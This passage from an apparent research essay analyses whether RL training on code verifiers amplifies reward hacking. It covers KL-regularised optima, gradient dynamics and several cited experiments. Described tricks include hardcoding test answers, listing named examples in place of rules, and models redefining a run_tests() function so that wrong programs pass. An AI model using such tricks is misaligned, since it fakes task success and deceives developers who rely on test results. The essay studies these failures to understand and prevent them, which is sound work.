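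The optimum does not preserve how often the model chooses each plan, so it can mostly special-case the tests even when the reference model plans a general approach far more often. Suppose the model again plans a general approach 30% of the time and special cases 1% of the time, but the task is so hard that the general approach passes in only 1% of attempts, while special-casing passes in 90%. Before training, 0.3% of all answers are general programs that pass and 0.9% are test-fitting programs that pass. If nothing else passes, then as β approaches zero the optimum special-cases the tests in 75% of its answers. The filter has reversed the 30-to-1 ratio between the plans without changing the odds between any two accepted answers.

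### When passing programs earn different rewards

So far, every passing program has received a reward of 1. With this reward, the model learns nothing from a group in which every program fails, so developers often use finer rewards. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) reports that several recent training methods use the fraction of tests passed as the reward. *Beyond Binary* (2026) generalises this to a weighted sum, in which some tests can count for more than others.

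Once rewards differ, so does the factor exp((r(f) − r(g))/β), and a small β magnifies small differences enormously. Take the case where a general program was 403 times as probable as a list of special cases, and suppose there are now ten tests. The general program passes nine and the list passes all ten. A truly general program could lose a test because the expected value is wrong, as in Anthropic's integral task, or because it exceeds a time limit. A nearly general program could lose one through a small bug. The list earns 0.1 more, and the odds at the optimum become:

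| β | Factor in favour of the list | Odds at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 365 to 1 for the general program |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 148 to 1 for the general program |
| 0.04 | 12 | 33 to 1 for the general program |
| 0.017 | about 400 | about even |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 55 to 1 for the list |

The general program and the list are equally probable when β equals the difference in reward divided by the logarithm of the prior odds, or 0.1/6 ≈ 0.017. A prior that favors the general program more strongly lowers this value very little. If the general program were a million times as probable as the list under the prior, the list's 0.1 advantage in reward would still make it the more probable program at any β below about 0.007.

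When a test is wrong, an all-or-nothing reward favors the list more than partial credit does. The general program passes nine of the ten tests and earns 0, while the list earns 1 and overtakes it once β falls below 1/6, or about 0.17. With partial credit, β can be ten times smaller in this example before the list overtakes the general program. But partial credit also rewards programs that don't solve the problem. A list that covers three of the ten tests earns 0.3, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would give it 0, the same as a program that crashes.

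*Agnostics* (2025) describes a real failure of this kind, with a cruder form of partial credit. It trained Qwen 3 4B to write Lua programs, giving a reward of 0.2 to code that ran without an error but printed the wrong output, and 1 to code that passed every test. The model focused on the smaller reward. It often announced a "draft" answer and wrote a program that ignored the problem, for instance by printing only the string "0" or some other fixed string.

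The formula partly predicts this. Suppose half of the reference model's attempts run but are wrong, earning the 0.2, and one in 10 million is correct. At β = 0.1, about 88% of the optimal model's attempts would be wrong programs that run, and about 0.05% would be correct. Below a β of about 0.05, correct programs would outnumber these wrong ones, because a weak penalty favours the answers that earn the most. If β was that small in the *Agnostics* run, the failure came from how the model learned, since the dummy programs were easy to find and the correct ones were not.

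Measuring the divergence in the other direction, as an average over answers from the reference model, gives a different formula but a similar result. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for that penalty. Answers with equal rewards again keep their relative odds, and the strategy with the highest reward takes almost all the probability once the gap in reward divided by β is large enough. If the general program and the list were the only possible answers, the list would reach 99% probability at a β of about 0.001 under this penalty and about 0.009 under the usual one.

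### A very weak penalty and no penalty

Setting β to zero removes the reference model from the objective and leaves only the expected reward. Any model whose programs always pass then scores 1, whatever mixture of passing programs it writes. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that, without regularisation, any distribution confined to the accepted answers is optimal, including one that puts all its probability on a single answer.

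The limit as β approaches zero is different. The table compares three models for the squaring task: one that always writes the general program, one that always writes the three branches, and the filtered reference model, which keeps passing programs in their original proportions.

| β | Always general | Always three branches | Filtered reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9609 | 0.9079 | 0.9618 |
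| 0.0001 | 0.99961 | 0.99908 | 0.99962 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At both positive values of β, the filtered model ranks first and the test-fitting model last. The gaps shrink in proportion to β, but the order stays the same for every positive β and disappears only at zero. Dymetman attributes this to the order of operations, because the ranking remains if the models are compared before β shrinks toward zero but is lost if β is set to zero first.

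At the optimum, a weak penalty therefore preserves the reference model's preference for any positive β, but this result does not apply to training without a penalty. Kruszewski and colleagues note that at β = 0 nothing safeguards the base model's diversity, and the same is true of its preference for general code. The mixture of general and fitted programs then depends on the path of training. Training might still end at general code, since a model that starts with odds of 200 to 1 in its favor will mostly sample and reinforce general programs, but the three branches would satisfy the objective equally well.

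A tiny positive β may behave much like zero in practice. At β = 0.0001, the model that always writes the three branches scores only 0.0005 less than the one that always writes the general program, and noise in the sampled rewards could easily hide that difference. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward pushes a model towards a few answers, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning to do so. Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models omit the penalty altogether, so the case in which the theory gives no guarantee is common.

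### Why the overall hack share can rise when no task's share does

A developer monitoring a training run usually sees totals over many tasks. The natural measure is the *pooled* hack share, the number of wrong accepted answers divided by the number of accepted answers, both counted across all tasks. At the optimum, the pooled share can rise sharply even though each task's hack share stays fixed, because training changes how many accepted answers each task contributes, and tasks with more accepted answers count for more in the total.

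Suppose there are two tasks, and the model attempts both equally often. On the easy task the reference model passes 50% of the time and 2% of its passes are wrong. On the hard task it passes 1% of the time and 90% of its passes are wrong. Almost all accepted answers come from the easy task at first, so the pooled share is low. As β falls, the hard task catches up:

| | Easy task: pass rate | Hard task: pass rate | Pooled hack share |
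|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 1% | 3.7% |
| β = 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| β = 0.25 | 98% | 36% | 25% |
| β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 46% |

The shares are still 2% and 90%, but the pooled figure in the last column has moved towards their plain average of 46%. Someone who saw only that column might wrongly conclude that training had taught the model to prefer wrong answers.

Li, Pandey and Chen give the general formula. If a is the reference model's pass rate on a task and ρ is the task's hack share, the total change in the pooled share as β goes from very large to very small is

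change = −Cov(a, ρ) / mean(a)

where Cov(a, ρ) is the covariance of the two across tasks. The pooled share rises when the tasks with low pass rates have high hack shares, which is what one would expect if models list answers mainly when they cannot find the rule. In Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication task, filtering alone raised the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points. They therefore report the average of the shares for each prompt, which the optimum leaves unchanged, so that any movement in it points to a real departure from the filter.

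## Why does actual training depart from that optimum?

Accepted answers keep their relative odds at the optimum, but training does not compute the optimum directly. It samples a few answers, takes a small gradient step on the model's parameters and repeats, often with no penalty. These steps can change the odds because they raise the probability of likely accepted answers more than that of unlikely ones, and because a step on one task also changes the model's answers to other tasks.

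### Probable answers reinforce themselves

In the simplest model of a single prompt, every possible answer has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. To keep the odds among accepted answers, training would have to add the same amount to each of their scores. Li, Pandey and Chen ran an update rule of this kind for 400 steps, and the hack share did not move. An ordinary gradient step follows a different rule:

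rate of change of the score of y = π(y) × (r(y) − V)

Here V is the model's current pass rate. The step is proportional to the answer's own probability, so for two accepted answers f and g:

rate of change of log(π(f) / π(g)) = (π(f) − π(g)) × (1 − V)

Whichever answer is ahead pulls further ahead, and the effect fades only as the pass rate approaches 1.

For the squaring task, suppose the model can write only the general program (2%), the three-branch program (0.01%) and one failing program. By the time its pass rate reaches 99%, the odds in favour of the general program have grown from 200:1 to about 14,000:1. On the hard task, where test-fitting programs started 1,000 times as probable as the general one, the same calculation gives odds of about 1,000,000:1 in favour of test-fitting. Gradient steps therefore strengthen the reference model's existing preference on each task, whether it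 favours the general program or test-fitting.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derive a similar result for GRPO without a KL penalty. With learning rate η, K sampled answers per prompt and a score A⁺ for each accepted one, the expected change in one step is:

expected change in log(π(f) / π(g)) = η × A⁺ × K × (π(f) − π(g))

They also point out that an answer with a probability far below 1/K usually isn't sampled, so it gets no reinforcement and loses probability as other answers gain. With groups of eight, the three branches would appear in about 0.08% of groups. In a small simulation, one accepted answer came to dominate even when all of them started equally probable, and which one did was random.

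GRPO gives a passing answer a higher score when fewer answers in its group pass. In a group of eight, a passing answer scores 2.65 if it is the only one, 1 if four pass, and 0.38 if seven pass. A test-fitting program that is the only one to pass on a hard task is therefore reinforced more strongly than any single general program on an easy task.

Penalizing failures can add to the concentration. According to *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025), when an update lowers the probability of a sampled token, most of the freed probability goes to tokens that were already likely. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that the more probable a correct answer as a whole is under the base model, the more likely training is to raise its probability. When correct solutions are improbable, training can instead reinforce the model's most confident wrong answers,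 according to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025).

Lochab and colleagues add a term that spreads probability evenly over the accepted answers to preserve variety. On mathematics problems, this raised the chance that at least one of many samples was correct. But with a weak test suite, the same term would push the general program and the three branches towards equal probability, removing the preference the hypothesis depends on.

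The outcome also depends on the optimiser. Under plain gradient steps, an answer that starts out less likely than another accepted answer to the same prompt cannot overtake it. The Adam optimiser divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradients, so a parameter with small gradients can still move a long way. Li, Pandey and Chen note that under Adam, a wrong answer can overtake a correct one that starts out more likely. When they gave every prompt its own parameters and used their largest learning rates, the hack share rose by 0.16 under Adam but fell by 0.08 under plain gradient steps.

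### Updates on one task change answers to others

A language model uses the same parameters for every task. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives how a training step on some prompts changes the output on another. Each sampled answer contributes in proportion to its reward and to a measure of similarity between the two cases. Li, Pandey and Chen use a version of this formula for whole answers. For N prompts and exact gradient steps:

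rate of change of log π(y | x) = (1/N) × sum over prompts x′ of Cov[ r(x′, y′), K((x, y), (x′, y′)) ]

The covariance is over answers y′ that the model might give to x′. K is the inner product of the gradients of two log-probabilities, that of y given x and that of y′ given x′. It is positive when a small parameter change that raises the probability of one answer also raises that of the other. If each prompt had separate parameters, K would be zero whenever x′ differs from x, and only the term for x itself would remain.

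Now take a wrong answer h that the model might give to many prompts, and suppose that K links h on one prompt only to h on the others, with strength κ. Each prompt x′ then contributes:

κ × π(h | x′) × (r(x′, h) − V(x′))

The last factor is 1 − V on prompts where the verifier accepts h and −V on prompts where it rejects h. Training on a prompt therefore raises the probability of h everywhere if the verifier accepts h on that prompt, and lowers it everywhere otherwise. If κ, V and the probability of h are the same on all prompts, the total is proportional to u − V, where u is the fraction of prompts on which the verifier accepts h.

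Suppose there are ten tasks and the pass rate is 40%. A trick that works on seven of them gets a total push of 7 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = +3.0, while a trick that works on two gets 2 × 0.6 − 8 × 0.4 = −2.0. Once the pass rate reaches 80%, the first trick's total also turns negative, at 7 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.8 = −1.0. Training can therefore make a trick more likely early on and less likely later.

A trick that works on few tasks can still spread if the model mostly uses it on those tasks. If the model uses the second trick ten times as often on the two tasks where it works as on the other eight, those two tasks count ten times as much, and the total becomes 20 × 0.6 − 8 × 0.4 = +8.8.

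Some evidence suggests that real language models share enough between tasks for this to matter. Tomihari compared the internal feature vectors that models compute for different samples and found an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When features overlap, part of each update also favours the rewarded token in other contexts.

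In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems whose prompts leaked the answer, then sorted responses into two clusters by the direction of their gradients. On coding problems, the clusters separated responses that relied on the leak from those that did not with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of around 80%. Responses that exploit the same loophole on different tasks therefore seem to move the parameters in similar directions, although the study did not test whether training on one such response makes others more likely.

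### A model small enough to enumerate

Li, Pandey and Chen tested the effect of sharing in their tiny multiplication model, a two-layer transformer with 101,706 parameters. The factors ran from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts, and the possible answers were the 100 two-digit strings. This small setup let them compute the exact probability of every answer at every step.

For each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong string that was not the right answer to any prompt. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong string, from each prompt having its own to all 64 sharing one. The verifier's false-positive rate stayed constant because it always accepted exactly one wrong string per prompt.

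Supervised training first produced a base model that solved some prompts most of the time and others almost never, and that put a little probability on the accepted wrong strings. It was right 44.1% of the time, and its hack share averaged 0.128 across prompts. The researchers then ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, using ten random seeds per condition.

With Adam, the hack share fell to 0.025 when each prompt had its own wrong string and rose to 0.160 when all prompts had the same one. Accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second. The table gives the change in hack share from the base model for this and other training methods.

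| Training method | Each prompt has its own wrong string | All 64 prompts have the same one |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | −0.104 | +0.028 |
| Adam, three times the learning rate | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | −0.103 | +0.663 |
| Plain gradient steps | −0.077 | +0.867 |

The rise in the first row is weak evidence of amplification because it depends on the highest of the ten final hack shares, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.56. Without that one, the average would be about 0.11, below the base. The other rows are strong evidence of amplification. Under GRPO the final share was about 0.8, and under plain gradient steps the model ended up always giving the shared wrong answer.

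The learning rate also affected whether training made the wrong strings more or less likely. At ten times the rate in the first row, even wrong strings that worked on only one prompt became more likely, and accuracy in that condition fell to 27.5%. But at every learning rate where training converged, the hack share ended higher when more prompts had the same wrong string.

To check that sharing the transformer across prompts was the cause, the researchers gave each prompt its own copy, started from the same checkpoint and trained for the same number of steps. The hack share then hardly depended on how many prompts had the same wrong string. With one string for all 64 prompts, the hack share fell by 0.090 and accuracy was 95.9%.

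The wrong string may have spread when correct answers could not because its gradients were more similar across prompts. When all prompts had the same wrong string, the gradients that raised its probability on different prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.29. The average for correct answers was 0.03, since each product has to be learned more or less separately.

The result also depended on the probabilities the base model assigned before training. In the main experiment, the base model gave the wrong string more probability on prompts where the verifier accepted it. A second experiment used a base model that gave one wrong string nearly the same probability on every prompt, and varied only where the verifier accepted that string. Training then suppressed the string even when the verifier accepted it on half the prompts, because training on the other half lowered its probability at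 full strength.

These results show that the number of errors in a verifier is a poor guide to the harm they do. One experiment exposed a base model to both kinds of error and compared two repairs, each removing 64 accepted errors. Final accuracy was higher after removing the string that all prompts shared than after removing the 64 separate strings, by 8 percentage points at the standard learning rate and 38 at three times that rate.

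### What the KL penalty changed

Li, Pandey and Chen also added a KL penalty. When each prompt had its own wrong string, raising β to 0.3 returned the hack share to the base model's level, as the theory of the optimum predicts. But accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty brought back wrong answers that training without it had nearly eliminated.

The restored hack share accounts for most of the lost accuracy. If 12.8% of accepted answers are wrong, accuracy can't exceed about 87% even when every answer passes. The rest probably comes from prompts the base model rarely solved, where a penalty this strong leaves many answers that fail.

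A penalty that holds the hack share at 0.128 would greatly reduce hacking if training would otherwise reach GRPO's 0.8, but greatly increase it if training would otherwise reach 0.025.

It is unclear how far these numbers apply to code. Answers had only two digits, so a shared error had to be the same string everywhere, whereas two test-fitting programs can share a method but no literals. The researchers used supervised training to teach the model the wrong answers, so it did not have to discover them. The simple formula in u and V also describes only part of the influence between prompts. Its more detailed form, which uses the measured gradients and probabilities, correctly predicted the direction of that influence for 70% of individual prompts, and the influence it leaves out was about as large as the influence it covers.

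*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in language models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, where rewarding a word also reinforced the whole way of answering that went with it. The models solved sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and in some runs the verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, so accuracy stopped improving but did not collapse. When the word was "python", they wrote code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

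Egashira and colleagues then tried many three-token triggers. Among triggers correlated with wrong answers, the common ones caused collapse, while the rarer ones tended to disappear. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) likewise counts a systematic error as exploitable only if the model triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it. But every trigger that Egashira and colleagues tried appeared in 5% to 15% of the base model's answers, so even the rarer ones were hundreds of times as common as the three branches in the squaring example.

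### Two terms that drive the hack share

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, ask when the hack share grows across all prompts together. Let G be the correct answers, H the wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and N the answers it rejects. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. Write p for the pass rate and q for the hack share, and let s be the gradient of the log-probability of each group. Under exact gradient steps:

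rate of change of log(p_H / p_G) = p(1 − p) × [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² ]

They call the second term in the brackets *hack bias*. It is never negative, and it grows with the hack share because accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to how common they are. The first term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, is positive when the parameter change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. If it is negative and outweighs hack bias, the hack share falls.

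With one prompt, one answer in each group and a separate score for each answer, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q. The hack share then grows only if it is above one half, which is the self-reinforcement described earlier. In a model with shared parameters, the leakage can take other values, so a smaller hack share can grow too. In one simulation, the hack share started at 30%, and accuracy rose and then fell while the pass rate kept rising.

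Moya and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint with the correct last pair and errors in the rest, so copying the hint always passed. They first used supervised training on a mix of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 answers each, with no KL penalty.

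| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hack share | 56.2% | 97.8% |

All five seeds moved in the same direction, and a second mixture of demonstrations gave a similar result. Filtering cannot explain this, because it would have made correct answers more common too.

The setting favoured the hack in both ways described above. Accepted errors already outnumbered correct answers, and copying the hint worked on every prompt. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a model can come to rely on an established, reusable trick, but not how often it would find one by itself.

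### What the verifier's feedback cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that a developer will find the errors the verifier accepts, and stop reinforcing them, using the verifier's feedback alone. This holds even if the method has access to every prompt, sampled answer, reward and gradient, as well as the model's probabilities.

The proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, some accepted answers are correct and the rest are wrong. In the second, those labels are swapped. The verifier gives the same rewards in both worlds, so training samples the same answers, makes the same updates and leaves the same record. Any method that uses only this record must classify a given answer the same way in both worlds, so it must be wrong in one of them.

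Similarly, the record cannot show whether any accepted answers are wrong, since it would look the same if all of them were correct. The swap also means that no adjustment is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors, because one that makes them rarer in one world makes correct answers rarer in the other.

For the squaring task, the record might contain `n * n` with a probability of 2% and the three branches with 0.01%. The tests and these probabilities are consistent with a user who wants squares, but also with one who wants a function that returns 4, 9 and 25 for the inputs 2, 3 and 5 and nothing for any other input. We reject the second request as absurd because we know what people usually want from a function called `square`.

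Likelihood can therefore identify the right program only if we also assume that, among programs that pass, the more probable ones tend to be correct. This assumption would rule out the swapped world, so the theorem would no longer apply. Moya and colleagues make the same point about task knowledge in general, and they do not claim that every detector fails on every task. But the assumption needs its own evidence. The studies of patches and reranking gave it modest support among passing programs written by a single model, and it is false on any task where the model gives a list of answers a higher probability than the rule.

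The same limit applies to a KL penalty, which keeps the model near the reference whether or not the reference favours correct programs. Moya and colleagues show that, under exact gradient steps from the reference model, the divergence can't exceed (1 − p)/β, where p is the starting pass rate. The probability of accepted errors can't change by more than the square root of half the divergence. With a starting pass rate of 30% and the β of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, this bound is above 1, so it rules nothing out. Guaranteeing a change of at most 10 percentage points would require a β of 35. The real change may be much smaller than the bound, but the usual penalty weights give no useful guarantee of this kind.

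Correctness labels do break the symmetry. When Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of the accepted answers, about 72 per run, and used the results to correct each update, the same language model reached 95.2% accuracy instead of 2.2%.

### Answer lists and the habit of writing them

None of these experiments measured programs fitted to their tests, so applying the mechanisms to such programs is an inference. A particular list of answers is also different from the general pattern of branching on whatever tests appear in the prompt.

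A list that returns 4, 9 and 25 works on one task, and the model is very unlikely to write it for any other. Training on other tasks therefore does little to change the list's probability, which should depend mostly on self-reinforcement on its own task. The list should fade if the general program starts out much more probable, and take over if the list starts out more probable.

Branching could spread much more easily, because the steps are the same on every task. If the prompts show every test that the verifier runs, branching works on almost every task, like the wrong string that all 64 prompts accepted. Rewarding the model for branching on a hard scheduling problem could then make it more likely to branch on an easy one, even though the two programs share no literals.

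Hidden tests would discourage the habit, because every task where the verifier runs them penalises branching. They would discourage it less if the model can tell from the prompt which tasks have hidden tests and branches only on the others. A few tasks without hidden tests could then be enough to maintain the habit, as in the example of the trick that works on two tasks out of ten.

Writing general code is also a reusable habit, and it passes the verifier on every task the model can solve. Reinforcing general solutions on thousands of easy coding tasks could carry over to hard ones, whereas in the multiplication experiment, learning one product hardly helped with the others. The outcome would then depend on whether writing general code or fitting the tests gets more reinforcement in total. That depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks as well as the model's initial preference.

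*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines false positives that are specific to individual tasks, whereas a model that learns to edit the test file can pass any task. Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that this distinction may explain why earlier studies disagree about whether training amplifies hacks, but they have not tested this explanation on the models in those studies.

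## Do trained models inherit test-fitting from the base model or learn it?

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model samples, so any wrong answer it reinforces had some probability before training. The trained model has inherited its errors if hacks make up the same share of each task's passing answers as they did in the starting model, but if that share rises, training has taught the model to prefer hacks. The total number of hacks can rise in either case, because filtering for passing answers can by itself raise the share pooled across tasks once hard tasks start to pass.

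Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support both answers. In one, the share of wrong programs stayed almost exactly the same during training. In others, a trick that the model almost never used at first appeared in most of its answers within a few hundred steps.

### Ordinary errors that kept their share

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, published in July 2026, Chuyifei Zhang trained copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on the same 250 MBPP exercises with one of two test suites. The first was MBPP's own, with about three tests per task, and the second was a set of extra tests from the MBPP+ project, with about 105 per task. Zhang trained each condition with GRPO for 400 steps, using five random seeds and no KL penalty.

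If the model learned to fit weak tests, the copies trained on them should do worse on new tasks. Zhang tested all the copies on 292 held-out tasks, using the extra tests. Those trained with weak tests solved 0.20 percentage points fewer of them, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points more to 0.74 points fewer. Before the experiment, Zhang set 1.5 points as the largest loss that would still count as benign.

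The weak tests rewarded many false positives, meaning programs that passed MBPP's tests but failed the extra ones. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no significant trend. The share was similar before training, when Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and 15.3% of those that passed the weak tests were false positives. Filtering the starting model's programs with the weak tests would produce the same result, although the theory did not guarantee it without a KL penalty.

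The errors also stayed mostly on the same tasks. A task's share of false positives before training predicted its share during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 tasks where the starting model had produced false positives, they made up 45.9% of rewarded programs, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

Even the specific mistakes predated training. Zhang took 11 cases in which a characteristic wrong output kept earning rewards, sampled the untrained models again, and kept only the programs that the weak tests wrongly accepted. In 9 of the 11 cases, these programs gave the same wrong output at least as often as the trained models' false positives did. Pooling the samples from the study's three models, instead of averaging over models, lowers the count to 7.

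Training had many chances to reinforce these errors. In about 12% of the GRPO groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed was a false positive, so the update favoured only wrong code. Such groups did not become more common during training. On some tasks, the hack share started so high that it had little room to grow. On tasks where all of the starting model's passing samples were false positives, only 15% of the groups with mixed rewards contained a correct program.

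Zhang also checked the log-probabilities directly, using the final checkpoints of the two other models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. After matching programs for length, Zhang found no sign that training had raised the mean log-probability of false positives more than that of correct programs. The method could detect differences of about 0.001 to 0.0024 nats per token, which would change the odds for a 100-token program by 10% to 27%. The test therefore rules out large shifts but not small ones. For the Llama model, the result depended on how Zhang matched the lengths.

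This stability may arise because a correct program and a slightly wrong one for the same task share most of their code, so a gradient step that raises the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. In Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication experiment, by contrast, right and wrong answers were separate two-digit strings, and the share of task-specific errors fell sharply.

### What those errors were

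Zhang's false positives were ordinary mistakes rather than hardcoded answers. An audit of all 2,821 in the main experiment found that 47.6% were wrong programs. The rest failed the extra tests for other reasons, such as a faulty test, an input the task did not allow, or a time limit. About 7% of rewarded programs were therefore wrong. In the largest group of recurring errors, no two of the 55 wrong programs had the same text, and a search found no signs of deliberate exploitation.

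The experiment therefore shows that training can leave a model's bugs about as common as before. It provides little evidence about programs fitted to their tests, because the models apparently wrote none that training could have made more common.

The models were also small, at 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the exercises were short. When Zhang repeated the design with the deepseek and Llama models, the share of false positives stayed flat in Llama and fell slightly in deepseek. The share also didn't grow in new 800-step runs with three seeds each, although the Llama runs would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

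Training improved the main model's held-out pass rates by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, whichever tests were used for training. Stronger optimisation might also have a larger effect on the errors. On held-out tasks with weak tests, the Qwen copies trained on weak tests finished 1.6 points behind the others, which hints at harm. But the deepseek copies trained on weak tests finished 1.4 points ahead, so the Qwen gap may be noise.

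### Lists of examples in place of rules

The train puzzles that Helff and colleagues used are closer to test-fitting. The verifier checks only whether an answer labels the given trains correctly, so it accepts a list of the eastbound trains by name, even though such a list is useless for any other train.

To detect these lists, the researchers rename every train and car, leave the colours and other attributes unchanged, and check the same answer again. The rule "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car" still works, but a list that mentions `train0` fails because no train has that name any more. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes before the renaming and fails afterwards.

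The renaming test also catches lists written as general rules. GPT-5 once answered that a train is eastbound if it has one of several cars, but it identified each car by its individual name. Someone who checked only the form of the answer could easily have mistaken it for a real rule.

The table shows how many lists each model wrote, out of 250 tasks in each difficulty range. The last column gives the percentage of the hardest tasks for which the model found a genuine rule.

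| Model | Levels 1–5 | Levels 6–10 | Levels 11–15 | Levels 16–20 | Genuine rules, levels 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
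| Ministral 3 14B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

These counts add up to 500 lists, two more than the total in the paper's text. GPT-5 nano wrote 368 of them, so the overall totals mostly reflect one small model. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5 nano wrote a list 74% of the time.

Difficulty alone did not lead every model trained with RLVR to write lists. Olmo 3 32B found a genuine rule for only 2% of the hardest tasks, about the same as GPT-5 nano, and never wrote a list that passed.

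The link to RLVR is weaker than the table suggests. Helff and colleagues only presume that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 reasoning models with RLVR and the GPT-4 models without it. They also don't know whether OpenAI used any verifier with a similar weakness. Among the models whose training is public, all three Olmo models went through RLVR, but two of them wrote no lists. The three Ministral models learned to reason without RLVR and also wrote no lists.

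Comparing Olmo 3 32B with Olmo 3.1 32B is more informative because the developers used the same training setup for both but continued RLVR for longer in the second. The number of lists rose from 0 to 13 in 1,000 tasks, which is still only 1.3% of the later model's answers. A rise this large would be unlikely if both models wrote lists at the same rate, but this is one pair of models with one answer per task.

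### Two runs with different verifiers

Helff and colleagues tested whether the verifier could cause the lists by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps each. One copy got its reward from the original verifier and the other from the verifier that renames the trains. The researchers scored both copies with both verifiers throughout training.

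In the run with the original verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the original verifier's score kept climbing while the score after renaming levelled off, and by the end they differed by about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. If every answer earned either 0 or 10, lists would have made up about 35% of all answers. In the other run, the difference stayed close to zero.

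Helff and colleagues report only one run for each verifier, but the difference is large enough to be good evidence that the weak verifier caused the lists. It doesn't show that the model came to prefer lists on tasks where it had preferred rules. On a hard puzzle, lists may already have outnumbered correct rules among the starting model's accepted answers, as test-fitting programs did in the earlier example of a hard task. The model would then write mostly lists once it learned to pass, even though the hack share for that puzzle hadn't changed.

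Filtering could therefore explain both runs, since the renaming verifier accepts only the rule. The late, sharp split doesn't show whether lists started out more probable than the rule. Gradient steps favour answers that are already probable, so a rare answer that passes will grow slowly at first and quickly later in either case. Finding out would require sampling the starting model many times on the hard puzzles and counting the lists and rules among its accepted answers. Helff and colleagues do not report such a count.

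### A trick that works on every problem

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a loophole that doesn't involve fitting code to particular tests in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen 3 4B on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming puzzles. Each prompt said that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, but not that the model could replace this function by defining its own `run_tests()` in its answer.

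A program earned 3 points for passing and 0.5 for compiling, whether it solved the problem or replaced the test function. Some replacement functions did nothing. Others printed results without checking them, or contained expected values that matched the model's wrong solution. A few hardcoded the answers to several tests and checked only those.

The same researchers ran a first version of the experiment in 2025. Before training, Qwen 3 4B tried to replace the test function in only 0.09% of its answers. Within about 80 to 100 steps of GRPO, answers that exploited the loophole outnumbered correct ones in every run. After 200 steps, about 79% of the model's answers to held-out problems replaced the test function and would have failed the real tests. This evaluation used different names for the function, so the model had learned more than to write `run_tests`. Training on the same problems without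 the loophole left the rate near zero.

Before training, the model solved about 20% of the training problems, so correct answers were more than 200 times as common as attempts to replace the test function. This is roughly the ratio between the general `square` and the version with three branches in the earlier example. The model still learned to replace the test function during training.

A rate of 0.09% was enough for an attempt to appear about once every four or five training steps, because each step used 256 answers. If the attempt was the only answer in its group of 16 to pass, GRPO gave it a score of about 3.9, compared with 1 for a passing answer when half the group passes.

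The KL penalty could do little to prevent this. The settings for the later version list β as 0.001. A model that always replaced the test function, keeping the variants of that replacement in their original proportions, would diverge from the starting model by about 7 nats, because −log(0.0009) is 7.0. Under the formula for whole answers, the penalty would be 0.007 points, compared with the 3 points for passing.

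### How much of the growth could be filtering?

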